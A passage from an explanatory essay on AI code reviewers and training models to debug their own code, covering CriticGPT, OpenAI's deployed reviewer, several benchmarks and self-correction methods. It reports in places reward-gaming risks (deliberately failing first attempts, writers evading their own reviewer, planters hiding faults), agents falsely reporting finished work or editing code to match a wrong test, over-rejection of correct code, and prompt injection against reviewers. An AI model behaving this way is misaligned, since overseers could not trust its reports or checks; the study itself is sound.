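A contractor changes the second line to `return [[]] * n`. The result prints the same, but it now contains one inner list repeated n times, so adding an item to any inner list adds it to all of them. To keep the faults hard to find, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

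The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description. They rated each critique on a seven-point scale for whether it caught the inserted fault, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented faults. They also gave an overall rating. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

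Training worked better when the raters knew where the fault was. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better, and critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse in automated tests. This is a problem for the two-step proposal because its verdicts would come from ordinary review, where nobody has a list of the faults to check them against.

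The final step took place when the critic was in use. Longer critiques caught more real faults but also invented more, so McAleese and colleagues added a search that let them choose the balance. The critic wrote four possible first comments, and the reward model picked the best two. The critic continued each of those in four ways, and the process ran for four rounds, which gave 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search then returned the one with the highest value of

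reward model's score + λ × number of highlighted passages

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which miss fewer faults but make more false claims. The researchers could change λ without retraining the critic, but they did not know which value would be best for people who judge code.

### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted faults. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have beaten the models, but these contractors were the reviewers OpenAI was using.

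Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted faults and 63% of the time on faults that ChatGPT had made by itself. The second figure is more informative because CriticGPT had trained mainly on inserted faults. But a person had already caught every one of ChatGPT's own faults in this set, so it leaves out the faults that people overlook, which are the ones reviewers most need help finding.

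In another experiment, contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. The edited critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone, and raters preferred them 60% of the time, but they were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often removed comments and less often added them, so the edited critiques contained fewer invented faults than the model's, though still more than those written by people alone.

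McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it claimed to have found a problem, a person checked, and in 24% of those cases the person lowered the answer's rating substantially, compared with 6% when a second rater worked without critiques. The critic was finding real problems, but most of its claims did not lead to a much lower rating.

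Some evidence also supports training on criticism instead of verdicts. The researchers trained separate models to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether someone had inserted a fault. Critics still caught about 54% of the faults in the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong.

The main limit of the work is that the programs were short. ChatGPT's answers averaged 300 to 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or at most a few dozen lines of code. CriticGPT could not open other files. If the shop's shipping and voucher functions were in separate files, it could not have detected that the checkout page called them in the wrong order. The faults in the experiments were also ones that a reviewer can point to in one place. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about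 invented faults, and that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge an extremely complex answer.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is closer to the decision a reviewer has to make. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. They also did not measure whether better critiques led to a model that writes better code, which was the purpose of the work, because that experiment would have cost too much.

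### A reviewer for working programmers

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI later deployed. It examines every pull request inside the company and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 a day outside it. OpenAI trained it as part of its Codex coding models.

CriticGPT was poorly suited to finding faults between parts of a program, partly because it saw so little of the program. The newer reviewer can run code and read the whole repository, meaning all of a project's files. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model these abilities, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Both abilities should help with faults between parts. A reviewer that can open the shop's checkout page and run it with a voucher has a much better chance of finding the wrong shipping fee.

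OpenAI also put precision before recall. It accepted that the reviewer would report a smaller share of the real faults so that a larger share of its reports would be right, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of verifying − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a fault would cost 10 hours if it got through, a programmer needs half an hour to verify the comment, and a false alarm wastes another hour. If p is the probability that the comment is right, the comment is worth making when

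10p − 0.5 − (1 − p) > 0

This gives 11p > 1.5, or p above about 14%. Even if six out of seven such comments were wrong, they would still be worth reading. If the fault would waste only one hour, the threshold rises to 75%. The right number of comments therefore depends on the project, and OpenAI lets users adjust it with written instructions.

Verifying a comment may take more than half an hour. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed the reviewer was right. If verification takes an hour, the threshold in the first example rises to 18%.

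A more serious gap is that the formula gives silence a value of zero. Silence about a faulty program does harm if the programmer takes it as approval and reads the code less carefully. A reviewer that withholds its less certain findings will be silent more often.

Trębacz and colleagues don't use this reviewer to train the models that write code. For training, they want a checker that catches as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less. That checker can receive extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. They warn that a single checker could fail in both roles, partly because a model trained hard to satisfy it might learn overcautious or stylised habits that frustrate users. The two-step proposal doesn't distinguish between a checker used in training and a reviewer used in deployment.

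### Code from people and code from Codex

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes on its own. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But the 46% and 53% measure how often people act on comments, which is closer to precision than to recall. The 46% could stay the same even if the reviewer missed twice as many faults in Codex's code.

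A separate experiment tested recall using faults that an earlier reviewer model had found and people had confirmed. It varied how much computation the new reviewer could use to find them again. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the new reviewer caught a large share of the serious faults. This is some of the better evidence that checking code can take less computation than writing it. But recall was consistently lower on Codex's code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as computation was reduced. The test also includes only faults that a model had found, so it can't measure what such reviewers miss.

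The writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, and training could teach the writer to produce code that the reviewer doesn't flag. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for this but have no clean way to measure it.

They also call over-reliance "a serious risk", since teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Trębacz said in the talk that OpenAI was already starting to see this happen. The company reports that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix, though it gives no figures. Of the programmers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% were often concerned that relying on AI makes reviews shallower, though 56% said they dismiss or flag inaccurate AI comments.

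People can become less thorough even when they keep reviewing. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a model's review to start from. Those who had one tended to focus on the places the model had flagged and searched less elsewhere. Having the model's review didn't save them time or make them more confident. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a better model might narrow people's attention even more, because they would have better reasons to trust it.

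### Correct code that models reject

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's emphasis on precision is sensible. Jin and Chen took more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models to judge, without being able to run the code, whether each solution met its written requirement. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

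The models often rejected correct programs. On MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 74% when it also had to explain its answer, and 88% when it had to propose a repair as well. But the share of faulty programs it accepted fell from about 4% to almost none. The effect was weaker in some other models and occasionally reversed.

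High recall is of little use when a checker rejects this many correct programs. On another set of tasks, HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 0.6% of faulty programs under the longest prompt but rejected 36% of correct ones. In the earlier program with 200 stages, ten of them faulty, a checker with those rates would normally catch all ten but also reject about 68 of the 190 correct stages. Only 13% of its rejections would be right, just below the 14% threshold from the formula.

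Leike and colleagues expected explanations to make a model's judgment easier to check, but Jin and Chen found that asking for them often made the judgment worse. When models wrongly rejected correct code, nearly half of their explanations cited faulty logic, often without any input to demonstrate it. Others relied on requirements that weren't in the task or wrongly identified boundary errors, such as a `>=` that supposedly should have been `>`. Even when a model correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation frequently gave the wrong kind of fault.

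A complaint is much easier to check if it comes with a failing input. In a related remedy, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the model's proposed repair, and overruled the model's rejection if the original passed the tests and the repair changed nothing or broke something. The average false rejection rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, though the models accepted slightly more faulty programs. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which correct solutions pass almost by definition, so a company with less complete tests will probably see a smaller gain.

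Newer models can also damage correct code when they review it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's solutions to 116 competition problems. The reviewer could not run anything and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

| Writer | Passed without review | Passed after the other model's review | Repaired | Broken |
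|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 had only ten failing programs to repair among Claude's solutions, and 106 working ones it could break. A reviewer allowed to change code can do more harm when more of the original code works. The gain in the first row may also overstate Claude's skill at finding faults, because a reviewer that returns a whole program can solve the problem again instead of looking for the fault. The 89.7% is close to what Claude scored on its own.

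### Reviewers tested on real pull requests

Competition problems have complete written requirements, which pull requests often lack. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, asked nine AI systems to review 174 real pull requests from 11 open-source Python projects. They found the pull requests by tracing user-reported faults back to their source.

The best two systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the faults and nearly half of the most serious ones. Both systems drafted a review, criticised it and revised it. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, found that this kind of self-criticism catches more faults but adds noise. In the newer tests, self-criticism caught more faults and reduced noise. None of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and the systems Pereira and colleagues built were fairly simple, so a reviewer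 with the tools that OpenAI describes might do better.

Finding a third of the faults is better than it sounds, because projects had merged all of these pull requests, so any people who reviewed them had missed the faults. But the set contains no faults that human reviewers caught before merging, so it can't show whether models or people are better reviewers overall.

The same study tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. The tool found only 8.1% of the known faults, although 78% of its comments were useful. A reviewer can evidently please its users while missing most faults. This is a reason for caution about the figures OpenAI published from everyday use of its reviewer, such as 80% of reactions to comments being positive, because they too describe only the comments the reviewer made.

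In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) collected problems that human reviewers had raised and turned each into a test that the code would pass only after someone fixed the problem. An AI tool reviewed the original code, a coding agent revised the code based on that review, and the researchers ran the test. Four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved only about 40% of the cases.

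This standard is strict. In one case, a human reviewer wanted a database field with no length limit. Claude Code flagged the limit as too short but suggested a higher one, so the revised code failed the test. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that the tools often commented on different aspects of the code than people did. Models can find faults that people let through, but they also miss many problems that people raise, so there is a good case for using both models and human reviewers.

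According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers who received code suggestions from both people and AI agents adopted 56.5% of the human suggestions and 16.6% of the AI ones. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's 46% and 53%, which count any change to the code after a comment.

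### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper without new data, argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most code. It claims that AI agents can serve every purpose of code review, including catching faults and spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost. It also claims that having people review what agents write will not work, because the reviewers can't keep up and end up approving code that merely looks right. Finally, it argues that the cost of human review, which takes 10 to 15% of developers' hours at large organisations, now exceeds its benefit.

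The second claim is the most convincing, and it is consistent with the uncommented approvals at the firm He and colleagues studied. A compulsory approval that nobody has time to do properly may be worse than none if it makes others less careful. Reviewers at Chen and Stratton's firms were spending more time on review, however, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

The first claim has weaker support. Much of Monperrus's evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The best agents now solve more than 80% of these problems, but they start with a description of what is wrong. Pereira and colleagues built their test from the same collection and withheld the description, and their best systems found a third of the faults. The two results came from different models. They also measure different skills, so success at repairing known faults is weak evidence that an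 agent can find unknown ones.

For the third claim, Monperrus argues that agents miss fewer and fewer of the faults that people catch. He does not estimate how many such faults remain or what they cost, so he gives numbers for only one side of his comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' test, all four tools together still missed about 60% of the problems that people had raised.

Monperrus proposes requiring several independent reviewers to approve each change, in response to the objection that models miss faults. If three reviewers each caught a third of the faults, a faulty change would still get past all three about 30% of the time, even if their misses were independent. If each also wrongly rejected 30% of correct changes, only about a third of correct changes would pass. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a pull request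 to make the reviewing model approve it.

His proposal is milder than his title suggests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code subject to regulation, and would let agents approve the rest unless they flag uncertainty. Meta's RADAR already does something similar for changes it rates low-risk. Pereira and colleagues advise against even this, concluding from their results that agents should assist human reviewers instead of deciding what to merge.

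Monperrus may well be right about routine, easily reversed changes at a company with good tests. But something has to decide which changes are routine. If the agent decides, a person reviews a change only when the agent has already noticed a reason for concern. The shop's misplaced shipping calculation would probably have looked like a routine change to the checkout page.

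## Training a model to debug its own code

In the proposal's second step, the model that wrote a program looks for faults in it. But a model that mistakenly writes `>` in the shipping function has already read the rule about orders of 50 euros or more. To catch the mistake later, it needs either new information, such as a failing test or a reviewer's verdict, or enough knowledge to notice the mistake when it rereads the code. Training methods differ mainly in which of these they supply. Several reportedly need no human labels, so for each one we have to ask what it uses instead to judge whether code is correct.

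### Turning stage verdicts into a training signal

A common way to train a model to write code is to run each of its programs against a set of tests and reward the model only if every test passes. A program with one wrong line gets the same zero reward as nonsense. On hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails, the model learns very little. Judging each stage of the work separately provides more information because it shows how far the model got before making a mistake.

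A process reward model scores partial programs. It learns from partial programs labelled as correct or incorrect so far. The model that writes the code then receives some reward for each good stage as well as for the finished program.

The two-step proposal would have people supply the labels, but two groups that tried this on code found ways to produce labels without people. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, cut a program off after a given line and had a model finish it 20 times. If any of the results passed all the tests, they labelled the partial program +1, and otherwise −1. To find where the label changed, they cut first at the middle line and then kept halving the range, so a 100-line program needs at most seven cuts.

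In the shipping function, a human reviewer would mark the line with `>`. This method may not, because a later line could still make the program correct by adding an exception for orders of exactly 50 euros. If one of the 20 completions adds that exception, the −1 falls on the final `return 5` instead. The label shows whether this particular model can still correct the program, so it doesn't always identify the faulty line. If the tests don't include an order of exactly 50 euros, every line gets +1.

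Dai and colleagues then trained the writer on

reward = test result + λ × average line score − penalty for drifting from the original model

The test result is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. λ is 0.25 for failing programs and 0.025 for passing ones, so the line scores matter mainly for failing programs, which all get the same test result. The line scores are averaged because the writer could otherwise increase its reward by adding lines. Comments get a neutral label of 0 because they are easier to write than correct code.

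The gains were modest. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 27.5% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, after training on test results alone. It solved 30.1% when Dai and colleagues also used the process reward model, both to score lines of code and to initialize the training algorithm's estimates of how unfinished programs would turn out. The score on MBPP rose from 62.4% to 65.4%, and the score on HumanEval barely changed. The process reward model helped on answers longer than about 100 tokens and had a neutral or slightly negative effect on shorter ones. This is encouraging for a method meant for long programs, although 100 tokens is only a few lines of code.

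The results depended on which labels were used. With a second model, training on all the labels gave 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, below the 28.2% it reached without a process reward model. Training only on labels from programs that had started well and then gone wrong gave 29.8%.

*Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labelled lines of code as good or bad by having a second model alter or rewrite single lines of correct programs, then running the tests. At first some faulty lines passed because MBPP has only three tests per problem, so the researchers had a model write more. Their process reward model recognised 84% of the good lines but only 65% of the bad ones. The small model they trained with it solved 18.7% of problems at the first attempt, up from 18.0%, while one comparison model, trained to predict a single score for the whole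 program, solved 20.1%. With 80 attempts per problem, the process-supervised model did better, solving 63.8% against 57.9%.

In both experiments, tests determined whether code was correct. Human verdicts could reflect requirements that tests omit, such as the shop owner's wish to apply the 50 euro limit after vouchers. They would also be noisier, judging by how often OpenAI's contractors disagreed about critiques of ordinary code. Neither experiment shows how well a model would learn from human verdicts.

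### Asking a model to look again

In 2023 several groups tried the simplest form of self-debugging, showing a model its own answer and asking it to fix any mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues reviewed the results and found no major work in which prompting alone had succeeded without outside feedback. Huang and colleagues, among others, had shown that such prompting could make answers worse. Some apparent successes had used the correct answers during the correction, which gave away the information the model was supposed to work out. Another had started from weak prompts, so the first attempts were worse than they needed to be.

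Olausson and colleagues found that even strong models could not correct their code when they received test cases without the expected results. To detect an error, a model also needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output for a given input. For example, if its function returns 5 for an order of 50 euros, the model must be able to determine that the answer should be 0.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the exercise with Gemini 1.0 Pro on the 164 problems in HumanEval. When the model was simply told to look for mistakes, its score rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. Under Self-Refine, a better-known prompting method from 2023, its score fell to 52.5% because it broke slightly more working programs than it repaired. On mathematics problems, reviewing its own answers lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

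### Training the second attempt

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that models often have the knowledge to correct an answer but fail to use it, and set out to train them to use it. They first collected examples of successful corrections and trained a model to imitate them. The model learned to correct mistakes like those in the examples, which an earlier version of it had made, but not the different mistakes it made after training. It also learned to leave its first answer unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught models to do this too, because a good first answer left unchanged receives as much reward during training as a real correction.

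Their own method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. This gives it practice at making real changes. In the second stage both attempts earn reward, and the second also carries a bonus for improvement:

second-attempt reward = r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the corresponding attempt passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 2, the reward is 3 for repairing a faulty program, 1 for leaving a correct one correct, and −2 for breaking it. Before its second attempt, the model receives only an instruction that there might be an error, not the test results.

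Under this formula, whenever α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets more total reward than two right answers, so a model could increase its reward by deliberately getting its first attempt wrong. There is little sign that the model learned to do this. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on mathematics and fell by only two problems on HumanEval.

The HumanEval results compare SCoRe with the untrained model, with Self-Refine, and with Pair-SFT, which trains a model on wrong programs paired with right ones:

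| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| Pair-SFT | 56.1% | 54.3% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

A model trained with Pair-SFT scored 59.8% at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as high as the 60.6% for one trained with SCoRe. But when it revised its own code, it made the code worse overall. The ability to repair another model's programs evidently doesn't carry over automatically to debugging one's own, so training a good code reviewer may not produce a good self-debugger.

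A second attempt also takes as much compute as a fresh one, so the fair comparison is with sampling more answers and choosing the most common. On mathematics problems, sampling 32 independent answers improved accuracy by 7.4%, while sampling 16 and correcting each one improved it by 10.5%.

SCoRe is good evidence that training can improve a model's judgment of its own code. During training, tests determined whether the code was correct, but in use the model had only its own knowledge to rely on. But it repaired just 25 or so of the 78 programs that failed at first, so a program it has checked and left unchanged could easily still be wrong. Kumar and colleagues used short functions and 2024 models, and trained a single round of correction.

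### Writing tests as well as code

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write both programs and their tests. Writing a test is often much easier than solving the whole problem, since it takes only one input and its correct output.

In the CURE method, the model writes several programs and several tests for each problem, and the system runs every program on every test. Each problem also comes with a few trusted tests. A program earns reward for each trusted test it passes, but it counts as correct only if it passes them all. A test that accepts every correct program earns one point for each faulty program it rejects, while a test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each faulty program it accepts.

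Suppose the model has written three shipping functions, one correct, one with `>`, and one that always charges 5 euros. The tests would earn these rewards:

| Test | Correct function | Function with `>` | Always 5 euros | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 20, fee 5 | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Order of 80, fee 0 | pass | pass | fail | 1 |
| Order of 50, fee 0 | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| Order of 50, fee 5 | fail | pass | pass | −2 |

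The model gets the most reward for testing the boundary case that was missing from the shop's original table. If the reward depended only on whether correct programs pass a test, the trivial first test would earn as much as the third.

Once trained, the model chooses among its own programs by counting how many of its own tests each one passes. Wang and colleagues worked out when this is reliable. Let p be the share of its tests that are right, a the chance that a faulty program passes a right test, and b the chance that a faulty program passes a wrong test. Then

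μ = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b

is the average lead that a correct program gains over a faulty one with each test. If p is 0.7, a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the lead is 0.29, and enough tests will almost certainly pick out the correct program. But suppose the model tends to misread the specification in the same way when it writes tests and code. With p and a at 0.5 and b at 0.9, the lead becomes −0.2, and more tests make the choice worse.

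After training on 4,500 problems, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters wrote correct code 5.3% more often at the first attempt. When they chose among several programs using their own tests, accuracy rose by 9.0%. CURE needs no correct reference programs, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, but it still relies on trusted tests to determine which programs are right during training. The trained test writer may be able to replace those tests later. Wang and colleagues used its tests as the reward for training another model and got improvements competitive with those from trusted tests.

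### Planting faults and repairing them

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, do without trusted tests and written bug reports. Their method starts with ordinary software projects and doesn't even tell the model how to run the tests. One model plays two roles, planting faults and repairing them. (For CriticGPT, people had planted the faults.)

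To plant a fault, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some of them fail. It also removes or weakens tests that would reveal the fault. The system then checks that the chosen tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail after the change, and that the weakened tests hide some of those failures. It also checks that undoing the change in any single file makes at least one failing test pass, which shows that every changed file contributes to the fault.

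The same model then tries to repair the project, usually eight times. It can read files, run commands and edit code, and it receives the removed tests as a statement of what the program should do. Before the first attempt, the system deletes the project's change history, which would reveal the original code. After each attempt, the system restores the original test files, so the model can't pass by changing them, and then runs the tests. The repair scores +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

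The reward for planting depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the planted fault fails the checks
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or none does
- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases

A fault repaired in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.775, while one repaired in seven of eight earns −0.575. On average, the reward is highest for faults that the model repairs about a fifth of the time, because harder ones too often go unrepaired in all eight attempts. Failed repairs become new faults to work on, which are useful because they contain mistakes the model made unintentionally rather than ones it planted. Both rewards update the same model, and the cycle repeats.

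Wei and colleagues tried this on a model with 32 billion parameters. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same model trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests.

The carefully designed reward for planting faults mattered very little, since a simple reward for any fault that passed the checks worked almost as well. A steady supply of new faults helped more, and training only on faults from earlier runs gave worse results. Letting the model choose its own kind of fault also gave worse results, because it tended to make trivial changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned most when instructed to remove whole pieces of code or bring back old versions from the project's history.

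The model inserts each fault itself, so the faults are known, and the project's existing code and tests serve as the reference for correct behaviour. If the original code contains a fault that its tests miss, this training treats the faulty behaviour as correct.

These gains, like the SWE-bench results that Monperrus cites, are in repairing known faults. The repairing model always has tests that reveal the fault, so its training doesn't show that it would notice one in a project where every test passes.

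Wei and colleagues also explain why this kind of self-play may stop working as models improve. In Go, the rules decide who wins, so two copies of a program can keep improving by playing each other. But a capable fault planter could write code that fails at random about 80% of the time and disguise the fault well enough that the repairer never finds it. The planter would earn nearly its maximum reward, and the repairer would learn nothing. The planter could also hide one type of fault more and more deeply. Wei and colleagues recommend drawing on many real projects and not letting the planter drift far from its original instructions.

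### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

To repair a program, a model must both recognise that it is faulty and identify the fault. A model can have either ability without the other. In Jin and Chen's tests, models often rejected a faulty program but gave the wrong reason, while OpenAI's critics could describe many faults that a model giving only yes-or-no verdicts had missed. A right verdict with a wrong reason is especially unhelpful in self-debugging because the system acts on its own criticism. If it rejects the shipping function because it thinks the fee should be 5.00 instead of 5, it will change a correct value and leave the faulty `>` in place.

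Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't solve this, because a correct verdict with an invented reason still gets the full reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to solve it for mathematical proofs. Its developers trained a verifier to find errors in proofs and added "meta-verification", which checks the verifier's criticisms. They report that this greatly reduced the number of invented errors. They also rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it. As the proofs became harder to verify, they used more computation for verification and trained the verifier further on the results, without human annotation.

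This is close to the second step of the two-step proposal, and the resulting model performed well on competition mathematics. In the later rounds, though, the information about errors comes from the model's own verdicts. More computation can reduce the verifier's occasional mistakes, but a mistake it makes every time would be included in its training labels.

It's also unclear how well the method would transfer to code. A reader can usually judge a competition proof from the page, but whether a program is correct also depends on other files, libraries, and what its owner wanted. One advantage of code is that when a criticism names a failing input, the system can check the criticism by running the program on that input, without a second model.

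### How coding agents debug in 2026

Coding agents now run a program, read the errors, edit the code and run it again, sometimes for hours. When an agent succeeds, it can be hard to tell how much of the success came from running the code and how much from the agent's own judgment.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much a model's judgment can help when it runs no tests itself. A model compared several unfinished attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified and chose which to continue. With the agent model Nemotron 3 Ultra, choosing one of eight attempts at random solved 58.6% of the problems, the judge's choices solved 67.6%, and the best of the eight solved 76.2%. The judge achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice, and the share was similar with a second model. The result reflects more than the judge's own judgment,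 because it could read the output of every command the agent had run, and its criteria drew on earlier cases that Yao and colleagues had checked against test results.

They also used a judge's scores for unfinished attempts to train a model, much as a process reward model would. A stronger model wrote the judge's criteria by comparing attempts whose test results it knew, so these criteria depended on tests too. The scores agreed with the tests on only about 60 to 65% of pairs of attempts, when guessing would give 50%. The trained model still solved 51.6% of problems, slightly more than the 49.7% it solved after training on finished attempts and real test results, and training used less than half as many tokens. Scores this noisy are evidently useful for training, but they would be a poor basis for accepting a pull request.

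Debugging still requires judgment even when a model can run its code. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine recent models 69 long tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. The agents could run code freely, and hidden checks graded every step. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of its attempts.

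Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, so most failures were not for lack of time. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no remaining problems. Steps with such a report still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps, so on average the reports were only slightly informative. They were more informative for Claude Opus 5.5, whose failure rate was 26% after such a report and 43% overall.

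What an agent learns from running its code depends on what it compares the results with. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. One built a web page layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included only two such cases, while the hidden tests included 22. Zeng and colleagues found that when agents followed the same steps, successful runs differed from failed ones mainly in using an independent source of correct answers. One agent installed an established test suite for the network protocol it was implementing and fixed the faults it revealed. Another upgraded a library, compared the result with the original application, noticed that the behaviour had changed, and reversed the upgrade.

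Other agents found evidence of a fault and dismissed it. One had more than three hours left when it saw "not a number" where the documentation specified 0, but it accepted the result because the older code did the same. Another decided that 11 methods flagged by its type checker were acceptable. A third was building a mail server and had the official specification in its workspace. It wrote a test with a command's arguments in the wrong order, then changed the code to match the test.

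## Errors that the writer and the checker share

Suppose the shop's AI system reads "free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more" as "free shipping on orders over 50 euros" and so writes `>` in the shipping function. When it reviews the function, it compares the code with the same misreading and finds no fault. If it also writes the tests, they will require a fee of 5 euros on an order of exactly 50 euros, and the function will pass. This can happen even if the system isn't exploiting its checker, because the review repeats the mistake that caused the fault.

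A company can add a second checker to catch errors that the writer and the first checker share. How much this helps depends on how often the two checkers miss the same faults.

### What a second checker adds

Let m be the share of faults that each of two checkers misses, and r the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, a checker is no more likely to miss a fault when the other has missed it. If r is 1, they always miss the same faults. Then

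probability that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If the checkers are independent, only the m² term remains. The other term is the covariance of their misses, because a yes-or-no event with probability m has variance m(1 − m).

In the earlier program with 200 stages, 5% of stages contained a serious fault and a reviewer missed 30% of those faults. A second reviewer with the same miss rate changes the result as follows:

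| Correlation r | Both miss a given fault | Second misses a fault that the first missed | Chance that no fault escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 30% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | 65% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 100% | 5% |

One reviewer alone also gives a 5% chance, so a second who misses exactly the same faults adds nothing.

Adding more reviewers may not help much either. A correlation of 0.5 would arise, for instance, if no reviewer could find about 18% of faults and each reviewer independently missed 15% of the rest. The chance of a clean program would then be 14% with two reviewers and only 17% with a hundred. If the reviewers were fully independent, adding a third reviewer would raise the chance from 41% to 76%. Monperrus's proposal to have several independent reviewers approve each change therefore depends heavily on how independent they are.

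Some faults are harder to see than others, which is enough to make checkers' misses correlated even if the checkers don't communicate or resemble each other. If every reviewer misses 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each, the average miss rate is 30%. Two reviewers would then both miss a given fault 13% of the time, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

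### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority. The Airbus A310 used a simpler arrangement, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs disagreed. Some engineers also wanted to use agreement between two programs as a test oracle, so that they wouldn't have to work out the right answers by hand. These methods work best if separately written programs fail on different inputs.

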